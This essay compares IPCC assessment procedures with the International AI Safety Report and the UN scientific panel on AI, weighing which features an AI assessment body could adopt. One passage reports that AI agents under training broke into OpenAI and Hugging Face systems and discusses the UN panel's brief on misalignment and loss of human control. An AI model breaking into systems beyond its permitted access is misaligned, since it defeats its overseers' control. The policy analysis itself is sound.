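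This makes learning harder to measure. The weight formula would give a score of zero to an official who ignored the IPCC's figure in 2000, even though ignoring it was better than adopting it. A researcher studying delegates would need to record their reasons as well as their estimates.

The scientists in this dispute came closer to learning from each other than the officials did. Both sides began to measure the trees directly, which gave them evidence independent of the towers. The Europeans lowered their estimates, and most of the disagreement disappeared. In an informal 2006 survey, Lahsen found that Americans still favoured half a ton or less and Europeans and Brazilians half a ton to one ton. She notes that the political stakes had fallen by then because the United States had left the Kyoto Protocol.

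A few officials also changed their views. Core decision makers at first opposed the whole Kyoto scheme under which rich countries pay for emission cuts in poorer ones, until a few prominent people from universities, state government and civil society changed their minds. Another official, known for keeping outsiders away from policy, called such secrecy "unconstitutional" after leaving the government. Lahsen links the official's change of view to his change of job. He may have held the later view all along, which is a good reason to interview delegates again once they no longer represent anyone.

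#### What Brazil implies for the IPCC

IPCC leaders have long assumed that governments will not accept an assessment unless their own scientists help to write it, according to *Brazilian Climate Epistemers' Multiple Epistemes* (Lahsen, 2002). That assumption holds only if officials trust those scientists. Some of the most powerful officials in Brazil did not, and they suspected the best-connected researchers because of their links abroad. Adding Brazilian authors to a chapter would not have removed this suspicion.

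*O painel brasileiro de mudanças climáticas* (Duarte 2019), a study based on 25 interviews, describes two plans for a Brazilian climate panel. Scientists carried out the first in 2009 by setting up a national version of the IPCC. In the second, a senior climate official in the science ministry wanted leading Brazilian researchers to write rebuttals of IPCC drafts that contained claims harmful to the national interest. This plan failed because research funders would not support it.

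Such a panel could have corrected real errors about Brazil and would have increased the country's contribution to the review, but its purpose was to defend a position. An assessment body that judged its success by the number of comments from each government would have counted the panel as a gain.

An AI risk assessment body could face similar distrust in countries with few specialists, especially if those specialists trained abroad or worked for foreign AI companies. Before assuming that an author from a country will reassure its government, the body could privately ask that government whose advice it relies on.

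### Indian experts and the first IPCC talks

The political scientist Frank Biermann found a similar distance in India. For *Big Science, Small Impacts – in the South?* (2001), he interviewed Indian experts about the influence of global environmental assessments, including the IPCC's. He concluded that the assessments had made little difference to Indian expert debate, partly because they reflected the priorities of richer countries. Biermann studied experts rather than delegates, and his work predates most of the IPCC's reports. Still, it suggests that an assessment can be well known internationally and have little effect on the people a government would ask for advice.

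Tora Skodvin's *Structure and Agent in the Scientific Diplomacy of Climate Change* (2000) uses documents and interviews to explain how scientists and officials in the early IPCC managed to agree on a text. She attributes much of their success to skilful leadership and to a process that let scientists draft separately before they met governments. Her explanation of agreement is not evidence of learning, because skilful leadership can produce a text that everybody accepts without changing anybody's mind.

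### The 1.5°C report as a test

If approving a report gives governments a sense of ownership, they should find it hard to turn against it soon afterwards. The special report on 1.5°C of warming is a good test because governments had asked for it when they adopted the Paris Agreement in 2015.

In October 2018 the United States approved the summary without endorsing all its findings, and in December it joined Saudi Arabia, Kuwait and Russia in refusing to let the UN climate conference "welcome" the report. According to De Pryck and Hulme, the four governments feared that others would use it to demand stronger action. The conference eventually welcomed the report's "timely completion" and invited countries to use it.

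These governments had evidently understood the report, since they could see how others would use it in the negotiations. It is less clear what they believed, because the Americans put a statement in the minutes without naming the findings they rejected, and the other three countries could have opposed the word "welcome" while accepting every finding.

The result is also mixed on whether approval binds governments. A strong version of the ownership claim predicts that approving the summary in October would oblige them to welcome the report in December, and it did not. However, they fought over the verb "welcome" and did not challenge the findings. They may have thought that attacking an approved text would look bad, or they may simply have found the verb easier to dispute.

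De Pryck and Hulme point out that even when no government disputes the findings, negotiators at the climate talks struggle to agree on which are relevant and how to include them in decisions. A government can therefore keep an approved finding out of a decision without contradicting it.

### How national objections have changed

In the IPCC's early years, Saudi Arabia and the United States repeatedly tried to keep attention on what scientists did not know about human influence on the climate. In 1995, the Saudis fought the finding that this influence was discernible. By 2013 they were opposing the carbon budget, and in 2022 and 2023 they focused on the costs of renewable energy and on wording that left room for carbon capture.

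The trend continued when governments agreed the outlines of the next reports in Hangzhou, China, in February 2025. Saudi Arabia asked for a full assessment of technologies that remove carbon dioxide from the air. It and India also objected to putting "tipping points" in a chapter title. After informal talks, governments agreed to keep the term in the title but place it after "critical thresholds" (Keating, McSweeney and Tandon, 2025, *IPCC report timeline still undecided after ‘most difficult’ meeting in China*).

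Part of this shift may only reflect the reports' different subjects. The 1995 dispute was about physical science, while the 2022 one was about cutting emissions, which delegates could hardly discuss without arguing over energy. The physical science reports of 1995 and 2013 are more comparable, and between them the main Saudi objection still moved from whether scientists could detect human influence to what it meant for future emissions. But in 2023 Saudi Arabia still resisted singling out carbon dioxide, as it had in 1990, and opposed adding a figure that showed how emissions cause warming.

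#### Learning, tactics or new people

If delegates had learned, they should have dropped an objection even where it would still have helped their side. If they had only changed tactics, they would have given up an argument once it stopped working and found another that served the same interest. If new personnel were the cause, positions should have shifted suddenly when a government or head of delegation changed.

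Tactics explain most of the Saudi record. The country's interest in selling oil stayed the same, and its delegates objected to whichever findings seemed most likely to reduce demand for oil. Some of them may also have come to accept that humans are warming the planet, but only private answers, or interviews after they retire, could show whether they changed their minds or just gave up a losing argument.

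American officials may have learned a good deal over these years, but changes of government explain more of their country's position than what they learned. The first Trump administration cut US contributions to the IPCC in 2017 and distanced itself from the 1.5°C report in 2018. The United States later resumed its contributions, and in 2023 its delegates defended a sentence that named carbon dioxide and methane. After Trump returned to office, the United States stopped attending.

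#### The argument over naming speakers

Future researchers may find such changes harder to trace. At the Bangkok session in March 2026, governments disagreed over whether the IPCC's official meeting reports should name speakers. France and Germany complained that it was difficult to understand what had happened when speakers weren't named. Saudi Arabia and India wanted to approve the existing drafts. According to the Earth Negotiations Bulletin's *64th Session of the IPCC (IPCC-64)* (2026), India argued that the number of countries on each side was irrelevant because the IPCC decides by consensus. Governments put off approving the reports of three sessions.

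Delegates may make more speeches for their ministries and fewer concessions if the records name them. A new body could publish the names after a delay of, say, five years, which would protect the bargaining while preserving the evidence. The body would have to adopt this rule at the start, since governments with something to hide could block it later.

### The United States since 2025

The Hangzhou session was the IPCC's first without the United States. The US government had denied its officials permission to attend, and NASA had ended a contract for the staff who supported Working Group III. About ten people had to stop their IPCC work. Jim Skea, the IPCC's chair, said that the absence did not disturb the meeting and that nobody there mentioned it. He pointed out that about 60 member countries miss any given session.

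Funding was a bigger problem. According to Keating and colleagues, the United States had provided around 30% of all voluntary contributions since 1988, more than 53 million Swiss francs. That was over four times as much as the European Union, the next-largest direct contributor, had given.

On 7 January 2026 President Trump ordered government agencies to withdraw the United States fully from the IPCC as soon as possible, along with the UN climate convention and dozens of other bodies. In the memorandum, published in the Federal Register as *Withdrawing the United States From International Organizations, Conventions, and Treaties* (2026), he called membership "contrary to the interests of the United States" and did not dispute any scientific findings. The White House complained in a fact sheet, quoted in JURIST's *Trump orders US withdrawal from 66 international organizations, including UN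 climate bodies* (2026), that many of the bodies promoted "radical climate policies" and threatened American sovereignty.

The United States left the IPCC after more than three decades of approving its summaries, so a sense of ownership of past findings evidently does little to oblige a government to help produce new ones. American scientists can still contribute, because other countries, observer organisations and the Bureau may nominate authors. Gavin Schmidt, who directed a NASA climate institute, said in 2025 that there was no blanket ban on working with the IPCC. But authors without a sponsor may struggle to pay for travel, and those who serve will have no US delegation to take their findings back to the government.

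### What the timetable dispute reveals

The countries still taking part have spent nearly three years arguing over when to publish the next reports. In Hangzhou, the European Union, the UK, Japan and the small island states wanted all three working group reports in time for the 2028 global stocktake. India, Saudi Arabia, Algeria and South Africa wanted more time. Under a proposal from their side, the physical science report would have come out in July 2028, but the mitigation report not until April 2029.

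Tejal Kanitkar, a member of the Indian delegation, described this offer as a "considerable display of flexibility" and blamed developed countries for rejecting it. She argued that the extra months would allow more peer-reviewed research from poorer countries to appear. Skea also thought the opponents were concerned about having time to review drafts and were not trying to miss the stocktake, though critics suspect that some of them were. Both motives may exist within the group, since Saudi Arabia has an interest in a weaker stocktake that South Africa may not share.

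Governments fought through six sessions over a report's publication date, which shows that they expect the reports to matter. This supports the idea that approved findings have some force in later talks, but it doesn't show whether delegates believe them. A government could want a report delayed because it thinks the findings are wrong, or because it expects them to be right and inconvenient.

A promise made in one forum also had little effect in another. Simon Stiell, head of the UN climate convention, told delegates in Bangkok that 194 nations had recently emphasised the importance of the IPCC's work for the stocktake. Carbon Brief's *IPCC frustrating and disappointing meeting leaves AR7 timeline in deadlock* records his appeal, which did not end the dispute. Saudi Arabia warned at the same session that further delay could leave the IPCC without an approved budget.

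That nearly happened after talks in Addis Ababa in October 2026 produced neither a timetable nor a budget, partly because some countries thought that particular budgets favoured particular timetables. Fabrice Lambert, a Chilean delegate and contributing author, explained that without a budget the secretariat could not use even the money it had. Author meetings would have been among the activities cancelled. The deal reached online on 4 December covers only part of the 2027 budget, and Skea called it a "severe compromise", according to Keating. Governments will return to the timetable in Singapore in March 2027.

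Many governments had little say in the budget deal. More than 30 African countries had warned beforehand that unreliable electricity and internet connections would make an online meeting difficult. Hamid Abakar Souleymane, a negotiator from Chad, said that fewer than ten African countries managed to take part. The others are now subject to a budget they did not help to negotiate. If the same thing happened when governments approved a summary, it would be hard to claim that the absent governments had accepted its findings as their own.

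## How AI assessment bodies are set up now

The two main international assessments of AI are published without government approval. One is the International AI Safety Report, which grew out of the UK government's summit at Bletchley Park in November 2023. The other comes from the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI, which the UN General Assembly created in August 2025. Yoshua Bengio, a Canadian computer scientist, chairs the report and co-chairs the panel.

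The UK government cited the IPCC's practice as an inspiration for the Safety Report's principles, and Oweke, in *The UN's AI Panel Could Shape Global Governance*, places the UN panel in the IPCC's lineage. But neither body adopted line-by-line approval, and they differ from the IPCC in most other respects too. The table's entries for the two AI bodies come from their founding documents and their own reports.

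| | IPCC | International AI Safety Report | UN panel |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who nominates | Governments, observer organisations and Bureau members nominate authors; the Bureau selects | The chair picks the writers; governments, the EU, the OECD and the UN nominate an advisory panel | Experts apply through an open call; the Secretary-General proposes 40 and the General Assembly appoints them |
| Who writes | Several hundred unpaid authors | The chair and more than 30 writers | The 40 members, with drafting help from UN University staff |
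| Who reviews | Outside experts and governments | Outside experts, the advisory panel, senior advisers, companies and civil society groups | No compulsory outside review; members may consult experts informally |
| What governments may change | Any sentence of the summary, if the authors find the change consistent with the chapters | Nothing; their nominees can only comment | Nothing; the General Assembly can only give its views |
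| How dissent is recorded | A footnote or a statement in the minutes | A footnote or appendix, if an advisory panel member wants one | A general disclaimer; no procedure for individual dissent |
| How often reports appear | Every six or seven years, plus special reports | About once a year, plus shorter updates | Once a year, plus briefs |

### A chair with the last word

Under the Safety Report's founding rules, set out in the UK government's *International Scientific Report on Advanced AI Safety* (2024), the chair has final authority over the report's scope, writers and wording. Each country that attended the Bletchley summit can nominate one person to the advisory panel, which comments on drafts and should meet at least twice per report. The chair and the secretariat try to get the panel's members to agree. If the members can't agree, the chair decides, and those who still disagree with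 the near-final version can have their views noted in the report.

Under these rules, the governments that got figures on income groups removed from the IPCC's 2014 summary could have recorded their objection in a footnote, and the figures would have stayed unless the chair chose to drop them.

The UK government wrote the rules for the first report and planned to review them before any later report. Its July 2025 notice on the second report still referred to them. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) describes the advisory panel's role as "technical feedback only" and states that the writers "jointly had full discretion" over the content, which sounds more collegial than the 2024 rules. Neither the 2024 rules nor the 2026 report gives any government the final say.

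Eighteen companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Meta, reviewed the 2026 edition of the Safety Report, but none of its writers listed an AI developer as their employer. Companies therefore have less direct control over the text than in the IPCC, where a Saudi Aramco employee helped to run a chapter. Their influence as reviewers is harder to trace, because the IPCC publishes review comments and the authors' replies. The Safety Report's writers use feedback "where appropriate", and the founding rules don't require anyone to publish it. Unless the secretariat publishes it anyway, outsiders can't see what OpenAI asked for or whether it succeeded.

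New versions of the report have come out quickly. An interim version appeared in May 2024 and the first full edition in January 2025. Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2025) published a "key update", *International AI Safety Report 2025*, that October, and the second edition followed in February 2026. The founding rules make this pace easier by allowing writers to cite good sources that have not been peer reviewed. The second edition concentrates on risks from the most capable systems and drops subjects such as bias, privacy and copyright, partly because the UN panel was expected to cover broader concerns.

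### Who backed the 2026 edition

The *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, 2025) listed nominees from 30 countries. The 2026 edition lists 29 countries, including China, India, Saudi Arabia, Brazil, Japan, Nigeria and the UK, along with the EU, the OECD and the UN. The United States declined to back the 2026 edition. It apparently dropped out while the work was under way, because the UK government's list of the report's advisory panel members still included a lawyer from the US Department of Commerce in July 2025.

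A government commits itself to much less by backing the Safety Report than by approving an IPCC summary. It backs the report by nominating one person. According to the disclaimer, the report does not necessarily represent the views of the governments that supported it, its chair or its contributors. The list of countries therefore shows which governments were willing to be associated with the work, but not whether they accept the findings, let alone whether anyone in those governments changed their mind.

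In July 2025 the nominees from France, Singapore and Saudi Arabia were government officials, those from India and Brazil were professors, and Japan's was an executive at Sony. The UK government expected all of them to "share and promote the findings" at home. This expectation is the closest the Safety Report comes to the sense of ownership that IPCC approval is meant to create among governments. Officials may feel less bound by a sentence they could not block, but nobody has tested this.

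### Forty experts and a broad consensus

The UN General Assembly's *Terms of reference and modalities for the establishment and functioning* (2025) calls for one report a year from the UN panel on the opportunities, risks and impacts of AI. The report must be relevant to policy without prescribing it, and the panel may not cover military uses. The panel can also issue thematic briefs whenever it thinks them necessary. Its 40 members serve for three years in a personal capacity. No more than two may share a nationality or affiliation, and none may work for the UN.

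More than 2,600 people from over 140 countries applied, according to the panel's *FAQ*, so about one in 65 got a place. Governments could nominate candidates, but the Secretary-General chose the list. In February 2026, the General Assembly voted to appoint the members, according to Minkara of the UN's Washington office.

The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI first met on 3 March and released a preliminary report (2026) on 1 July, in time for a UN meeting on AI governance in Geneva the following week. The panel says the work involved one three-day meeting in person and more than 60 online. It calls the report a foundation for "wider consultation with external experts". The IPCC does that consultation before publication, when reviewers can still get mistakes corrected. The panel's next annual report, which it describes as its first comprehensive one, is due in 2027.

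Members of the UN Scientific Panel on AI call their preliminary report a "broad consensus" and add that nobody has to endorse every point. This let 40 people publish together after three months without getting stuck on single sentences. But readers can't tell which points some members rejected, or how many did. Tucker, Dignum and colleagues (2026), in *The UN Scientific Panel on AI's Preliminary Report*, object that the panel has smoothed over disagreement it is supposed to document. They want the panel to explain what counts as consensus, publish competing positions and use calibrated language.

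The complaint is mostly fair. The report does list seven areas where the panel cannot yet draw confident conclusions, such as the effect of AI on jobs, but these are gaps in the evidence that the members may well agree on. On paper, the Safety Report has the better rule, because a dissenting member of its advisory panel can at least ask for a footnote.

### A brief within three months

The UN panel's first thematic brief shows how fast a body of this kind can work. Between May and July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was training and testing broke into parts of OpenAI's systems and those of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. The panel published its brief on 21 September. The IPCC's special report on 1.5°C took almost three years from request to approval, but it was a far longer document and covered a much larger subject, so only part of the difference is due to the rules.

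The rules did help, because the panel could choose the subject itself and had no approval session to prepare for. The panel confirms in a press release, *Key Risk Factors for AI Loss of Control Came Together* (2026), that its findings are "not subject to UN review or approval". It also had evidence available. Its web page for the brief, *AI Agents, Misalignment and the Risk of Losing Human Control*, lists disclosures by both companies and an investigation by METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI systems. The panel had no power to make the companies disclose anything.

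To save more time, the panel released the brief as an "advance unedited version", which it can update later while keeping the earlier versions listed. The brief gave no probability for a severe loss of control and made no recommendations. Oweke notes that briefs receive less scientific scrutiny than annual reports. Corrections may also come too late for the most important readers, the world leaders, because the panel timed the release for the week they gathered in New York.

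In *The UN's AI Panel Sees Misalignment. We See Corporate (Mis)Behavior*, Tucker, Dignum and Ericson (2026) dispute both the choice of incident and how the panel presents it. They think that a company failed to secure its tests and that the panel turned this into a story about the goals of AI agents. The panel partly agrees. In its press release, it calls neglect of basic cybersecurity the "immediate lesson" but treats agents that adopt their own goals as the graver concern.

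A review stage could bring out this sort of dispute before publication. Under the IPCC's rules, the three critics could have registered as reviewers and received written replies to their comments, but the brief would have come out months later. A possible compromise is to publish quickly, invite comments on the first version and answer them in the second.

### What an agreed definition can leave out

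Critics have also attacked the preliminary report's definition of AI. *How the UN's Scientific Panel Erases Human Responsibility for AI* (Salvaggio, 2026) compares it with earlier official definitions. In 2019 the OECD, an organisation of mostly rich countries, defined an AI system as one that works towards "human-defined objectives" and is "designed to operate" with some autonomy. The OECD dropped both phrases in 2023, and the EU's AI Act of 2024 restored "designed to operate". The UN panel defined AI as systems that "perceive, learn and act", without mentioning objectives or the people who build the systems.

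Salvaggio argues that policymakers who rely on this wording may overlook the developers' responsibility. One could reply that a definition of a car need not mention carmakers. Salvaggio also quotes a later passage in the report that attributes harm mainly to "design and deployment decisions", so the panel did not ignore developers altogether. Still, lawmakers tend to borrow definitions without the surrounding text. The EU's wording closely follows the OECD's, and an omission can be copied in the same way.

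Nobody outside the panel knows how the omission happened. Salvaggio suspects the influence of Bengio, who often warns about systems that act in ways their designers did not expect. It's just as possible that 40 people from different fields chose the vaguest wording because nobody objected to it, much as the invented panel of cyberattack experts settled on "unlikely". Tucker and colleagues have asked the panel to publish meeting summaries and records of its deliberations, which would show whether any member proposed mentioning developers and what the others replied.

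### Are the rival camps represented?

Neither body publishes a breakdown of its members by views on AI risk. The UN panel gives figures for gender and describes its members' regions and fields. As with the IPCC, readers can learn little about coalitions from this information.

People from opposed camps worked on the Safety Report. Its senior advisers include Geoffrey Hinton and Stuart Russell, who have warned that humans could lose control of advanced AI, and Arvind Narayanan, who has argued that AI will change society more gradually than such warnings imply. Narayanan made that argument with Sayash Kapoor, one of the report's writers. How much each of them influenced the text is not public. An adviser may have read a draft once or argued over it for weeks, and because of the disclaimer, being listed can't be taken as agreement with the report.

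The best-documented divisions on the UN panel are between countries and between employers. The panel has two members each from the United States and China, and one from Russia. Oweke counts four members whose main jobs are at big American technology companies. Tucker and colleagues think the preliminary report puts most emphasis on the most capable models and catastrophic risk, at the expense of the harm existing systems do. They note that this emphasis matches the research interests of some of the panel's best-known members. They don't question anyone's integrity, but the panel has not explained how it ranked its topics.

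The two bodies also share people besides Bengio. Bernhard Schölkopf and Teresa Ludermir are senior advisers to the Safety Report and members of the UN panel, and Balaraman Ravindran, India's nominee to the Safety Report in July 2025, is also on the UN panel. The UN panel cites the Safety Report as evidence. If the two assessments agree, readers should therefore not treat them as two independent judgements.

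No published survey appears to have recorded what participants in either body believed before and after their work. The UN panel could still collect participants' baseline beliefs for its first comprehensive report, but not for its preliminary one.

### How close governments should be

Governments argued over their own role when they negotiated the UN panel. Oweke, who represented a bloc of 134 developing countries in UN talks on AI, reports that it wanted a limited link through which governments could guide the panel's administration and have more say in nominating experts. Developed countries firmly opposed any channel for government influence. Oweke warns that too much government involvement can make the science less credible, while complete isolation can make it irrelevant to the people who are supposed to use it.

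The negotiators could not agree on detailed principles, so they left the UN panel to write its own rules of procedure, though most of its members are unfamiliar with the UN. The IPCC also began without agreed procedures, but governments later wrote them.

Governments still have some influence over the UN panel. They appoint its members and can question its co-chairs up to twice a year. They can also reconsider its terms of reference when they review a wider UN agreement on digital technology in 2027. A panel that expects this review might avoid conclusions that powerful governments dislike, even though no government can edit the text. Such caution would be harder to detect than a deletion in an IPCC session, because there would be no earlier draft to compare with the final text.

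Tucker and colleagues worry about the panel's closeness to governments. In July they asked whether governments could filter its findings, as they can in the IPCC's summaries. The panel has since answered that question, at least for formal approval, but their concern about its funding remains. Germany, Japan, Spain and the private Omidyar Network Fund support the panel, which has not published the amounts or any conditions. *UN Acknowledges 'Conflicts' of Interest After Byline Times Exposes AI Panel's Ties* (Ahmed, 2026) reported close links between the panel and donors who had financed AI companies it assesses. Candidates had to disclose their interests when they applied, but the General Assembly did not require the UN to publish these disclosures. The IPCC also keeps its disclosure forms confidential.

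The Safety Report limits most governments' involvement but depends heavily on the UK, which commissioned it and owns the copyright. According to the UK government (2025), the UK will also provide the secretariat until the participating countries agree on a long-term home.

A 2024 paper from the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace argues that no single body is likely to meet all these demands. Broad political support requires many participants, who slow the work down, and accepting only peer-reviewed research excludes the newest information that companies hold. The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's *Proposal for UN Independent Scientific Panel on AI* would let an advisory council add dissenting footnotes to encourage political support, a rule similar to the Safety Report's.

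The United States has withheld support both from bodies that give governments a lot of power and from bodies that give them little, so its behaviour does not help to decide how much power governments should have. It turned away from the IPCC, where it could have held up any sentence of a summary, and declined to back the Safety Report, where its nominee could only have commented. It also objected to the UN panel, over which it has even less control. According to the Inquirer, a US official complained of the "nontransparent way" the UN had chosen the members and refused to "cede authority over AI to international bodies" that authoritarian regimes might influence. Two Americans still sit on the panel, because its members do not represent their governments.

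## Which IPCC features an AI body could adopt

An AI body could adopt more of the IPCC's procedures than the International AI Safety Report and the UN panel have, but some of those procedures depend on a kind of evidence that climate scientists have and AI researchers mostly lack.

### How AI evidence differs from climate evidence

Evidence about AI can go out of date within months. According to Reuters' *Unchecked AI progress may pose catastrophic risks, UN panel warns* (2026), the UN panel found that the complexity of the tasks AI can handle doubles every four to seven months. At that rate, it would double five to eight times in the roughly 32 months between the selection of authors for the IPCC's next physical science report and the report's earliest likely publication.

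An AI assessment that took as long as the IPCC's would mostly describe obsolete systems. This counts against adopting the IPCC's long cycle and its reliance on peer-reviewed research, which adds delay. At a workshop of 22 experts on modelling AI risks, Jackson and colleagues asked how often to update a risk model. The experts did not agree, but they generally wanted new evidence to trigger an update, such as the release of a much more capable system. Studies of slower effects, like changes in employment, could still follow a longer cycle.

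Companies hold much of the evidence about AI risks. Industry produced 51 notable AI models in 2023 and universities 15, according to *How the global community can come together to understand AI's risks*, a 2024 post on the OECD's AI website. By 2022 more than 70% of new AI PhDs were going into industry. The IPCC's system of open review would therefore work less well for AI, because outside reviewers can't check a claim that depends on a company's unpublished tests. The Global Observatory's *Four Ways the International Scientific Panel on AI Should Approach AI Risk* (2025) describes an option in which governments collect the data and the UN collates it, as the World Health Organization does for epidemics. That would cost the UN less, but most governments know only what the companies choose to tell them.

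AI researchers also disagree about how to measure the risks. Climate scientists argue over how much the planet will warm, but they all measure warming in degrees. AI researchers rely heavily on benchmarks, which are standard tests of what a system can do. Jackson and colleagues note that a benchmark can indicate whether a capability exists, but not how likely people are to misuse it or how much harm the misuse would cause.

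Combining such results into a probability requires assumptions that can greatly change the answer. Suppose a cyberattack has five steps and an AI system has a 50% chance of completing each one. If the steps are independent, the attack succeeds about 3% of the time. If all five depend on the same skill, so that the system completes either every step or none, it succeeds 50% of the time. Most current risk models treat the steps as independent, although the skills an attacker needs tend to improve together. An AI body would therefore struggle to copy the IPCC's practice of combining many studies into one range.

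Some of the most disputed risks have no long record of observation. The rivals in the satellite temperature dispute had decades of readings to check, but nobody can test a model of an AI catastrophe against past ones, and waiting for one would defeat the purpose of the model. The UN panel acknowledged this problem in July 2026, warning that by the time evidence is clear "it may be too late to act on it" (Xinhua, *UN scientific panel releases preliminary report on AI governance*, 2026).

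The lack of a record weakens calibrated language, since nobody can check the stated probabilities against what happened. It also makes seating rival experts together less useful, because fewer facts could prove either side wrong. Controlled trials can fill part of the gap, for instance by measuring how much an AI system helps novice hackers complete an attack.

### Judging the features one by one

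The table shows which parts of the case for each feature rest on evidence and which on analogy. The evidence comes from the IPCC or similar bodies, since nobody has tested these features on AI.

| Feature | Benefit sought | Condition it needs | Sign of failure | Basis |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Separate nomination and selection | No single government, company or chair picks the team | Qualified nominees from every camp | One camp fills most of the places | Evidence that it is workable; analogy for its effect on balance |
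| Seats for dissenters | Rivals examine each other's evidence | A narrow question that data can answer | Each camp writes its own passage and leaves the other's alone | Evidence from one case, the 2006 temperature report |
| Industry participation with disclosure | Access to unpublished evidence | Public declarations of interest and independent checks | Companies supply only flattering results | Evidence from the ozone panels; analogy for AI |
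| Public replies to comments | Outsiders can trace who influenced the text | Enough time, and a closing date for edits | Replies thank the reviewer but give no reasons | Evidence that it exposes influence |
| Calibrated language | Readers learn how sure the authors are | A precisely defined outcome and date | Nearly every finding gets the same term | Analogy, because AI lacks the record to check it |
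| Recorded disagreement | Readers see what agreed wording hides | Dissenters give their evidence | Dissents state a position without reasons | Mostly analogy, because IPCC participants rarely use it |
| Line-by-line approval | Governments find it awkward to disown the text | Findings that authors can defend with more data | Deletions cluster around governments' own conduct | Evidence of deletions; mixed evidence of lasting support |

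#### Choosing the experts

An AI body could easily copy the IPCC's separation of nomination from selection. *AIGI Proposal for UN Independent Scientific Panel on AI* (Morse, Trager and Lall, 2025), an Oxford plan written while governments were negotiating the UN panel, suggests letting anyone apply, having the UN Secretary-General propose 15–20 experts, and having a council of 40 member states approve them. It would exclude anyone whom a company or government currently employs or pays substantial fees.

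That exclusion removes the most obvious conflicts of interest, but it also shuts out many of the people who know the newest systems best. Morse and colleagues therefore allow up to three experts with industry ties in each of the four working groups beneath the main committee. Each group has 15–20 members, so these experts could make up 15–20% of a group. In the IPCC's 2022 mitigation report, 6% of authors came from the private sector.

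Reserving seats for dissenters is harder, because it isn't clear who they are. AI researchers, unlike climate scientists, are divided over the central questions of their field. *NeurIPS should lead scientific consensus on AI policy* (Bommasani, 2025) points out that some experts expect AI to replace all human labour by 2027, while others consider it an important but normal technology. A body that set aside two seats for dissenters would first have to decide which of these views was mainstream.

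An AI body would do better to put people from each camp on every disputed chapter. The selectors could use the private questionnaire described earlier to check the balance before they announce the team. Morse and colleagues also want reports to include all "credible positions". This is sensible, but somebody still has to decide which positions are credible, and a poorly supported claim can gain respectability by appearing next to a strong one.

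#### Getting evidence from companies

Morse and colleagues would keep most company representatives on a separate advisory council. It would meet at least three times a year, comment on the draft, and add a footnote if all its members agreed. They would probably rarely agree, because the council would include both small firms and the largest developers.

A council can give advice without handing over any data. *The Future of International Scientific Assessments of AI's Risks* (Pouget, Dennis and colleagues, 2024) suggests that trusted intermediaries, such as the AI safety institutes that several governments have set up, could collect test results from companies, remove or combine the confidential details, and pass the rest to the scientists. Participants in Jackson and colleagues' workshop had a similar idea and cited NASA's Aviation Safety Reporting System, which exists because companies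 hesitated to give safety data directly to their regulators. They also wanted legal protection for anyone who reports a danger in good faith before there is a fix, and thought that no organisation should audit a developer it also works for.

Intermediaries would help an assessment more than they would help rivals learn from each other. If only one camp has seen the original test results, the other has to take them on trust and may reasonably refuse to. The body could ask companies to give at least one expert from each camp the same confidential access. This recommendation is based on an analogy with the satellite dispute, where both sides could examine the data.

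#### Comments, probabilities and dissent

Publishing replies to comments would take an AI body little beyond staff time. Without a record like the one Crippa and Bayer used to study the IPCC, critics would have to guess who influenced the text. Tucker and colleagues complain that the UN panel has not shown how it secures its independence, and published replies would be one way to show it. Some comments on AI will contain trade secrets or instructions that could help an attacker. The body could withhold those details but still publish who commented, on which finding, and whether the text changed.

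Calibrated language needs more adaptation. A statement that AI is "likely" to cause serious harm has no clear meaning unless it defines the harm and gives a date. Even then, estimates from different models may vary too much to support a probability. But Jackson and colleagues observe that models with very different estimates of total damage can still rank safeguards in the same order. One model might put annual losses from AI-aided fraud at $2 billion and another at $40 billion, while both show that identity checks prevent more of it than warnings do. An AI body could then express high confidence in the comparison without putting a probability on the total. If an estimate covers only some of the ways harm could occur, the body should also label it a lower bound.

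The UN's Independent International Scientific Panel on AI followed another useful practice in its September brief. It separated what the OpenAI and Hugging Face incident had shown from what more capable agents might do later, and it declined to treat uncertainty about a severe loss of control as a sign that the systems would stay controllable.

Recording dissent in a footnote can achieve little. Pouget and colleagues quote the Irish representative's objection to the 2024 interim version of the Safety Report, that "the general tone of the report is excessively negative". Readers can't tell from this which findings the representative thought were wrong. A better rule would require dissenters to name the finding they dispute, cite their evidence and explain what would change their minds.

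Bommasani credits the IPCC with attaching dissenting comments from authors and reviewers to its reports. Formal minority statements are rare at the IPCC, so an AI body that routinely recorded disagreement would improve on it.

#### What approval would add

Hughes, Beynon and McDonnell (2025) defend line-by-line approval in *Understanding Lessons from the IPCC to Inform the AMR Panel*, which advises the designers of a new panel on antimicrobial resistance. They argue that people who have to act on an assessment should help produce it, though they accept that this brings politics into the work. Their evidence comes from long study of the IPCC and from interviews and roundtables with 14 participants and researchers. It is good evidence of what experienced people believe about approval, but it does not measure approval's effects.

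*Foundations of Scientific Consensus for International Cooperation*, a UN University brief (Velasco, Fournier-Tombs and colleagues, 2025), describes an international assessment of farming that involved more than 400 experts between 2005 and 2008. The assessment criticised industrial agriculture, and the United States, Canada and Australia rejected it. Scientific effort alone evidently does not persuade governments whose economic interests are at stake.

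The UN's committee on atomic radiation, founded in 1955, has been more successful. Governments supply it with data and review its drafts but do not approve its reports, and regulators have used its findings to set safety standards for decades. Pouget and colleagues doubt that AI experts could work the same way, because radiation science is fairly stable and the committee avoids economic questions. Their doubt is reasonable, but it applies more to a report on AI and jobs than to one on whether a particular safeguard works.

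Requiring consensus also delays publication, as the dispute over the IPCC's timetable shows. Varadhan (2026), in *Top global climate science body suspends meeting without deal on major review*, reports that countries may have to decide their next steps on climate without agreed science on whether some warming is reversible. An AI body should fix its publication dates in its founding rules, so that no government can delay a report by disputing the schedule. Fixed dates matter even more for AI than for climate because evidence about AI goes out of date faster.

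### Rival plans for an AI assessment

Pouget and colleagues propose two assessments. The UN would spend several years on a broad report about AI's benefits and risks, which governments would help write, as they do in the IPCC. Independent scientists outside the UN would report at least once a year on risks from the most advanced systems. The two groups could share experts and hold joint events, but neither should wait for the other. Otherwise, a stalled negotiation at the UN could delay the scientists' report.

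None of the hosts considered for the independent report seemed ideal. The AI safety institutes had close links to developers but represented few countries. The OECD had experience producing annual reports but could not easily include China as an equal partner. The International Science Council, a non-governmental body, had a wider membership but less reliable funding.

Governments have since ended up with two fairly quick AI assessments that experts control and no slow one that governments negotiate. If Pouget and colleagues are right that negotiating a text builds political will, no AI assessment yet provides that benefit.

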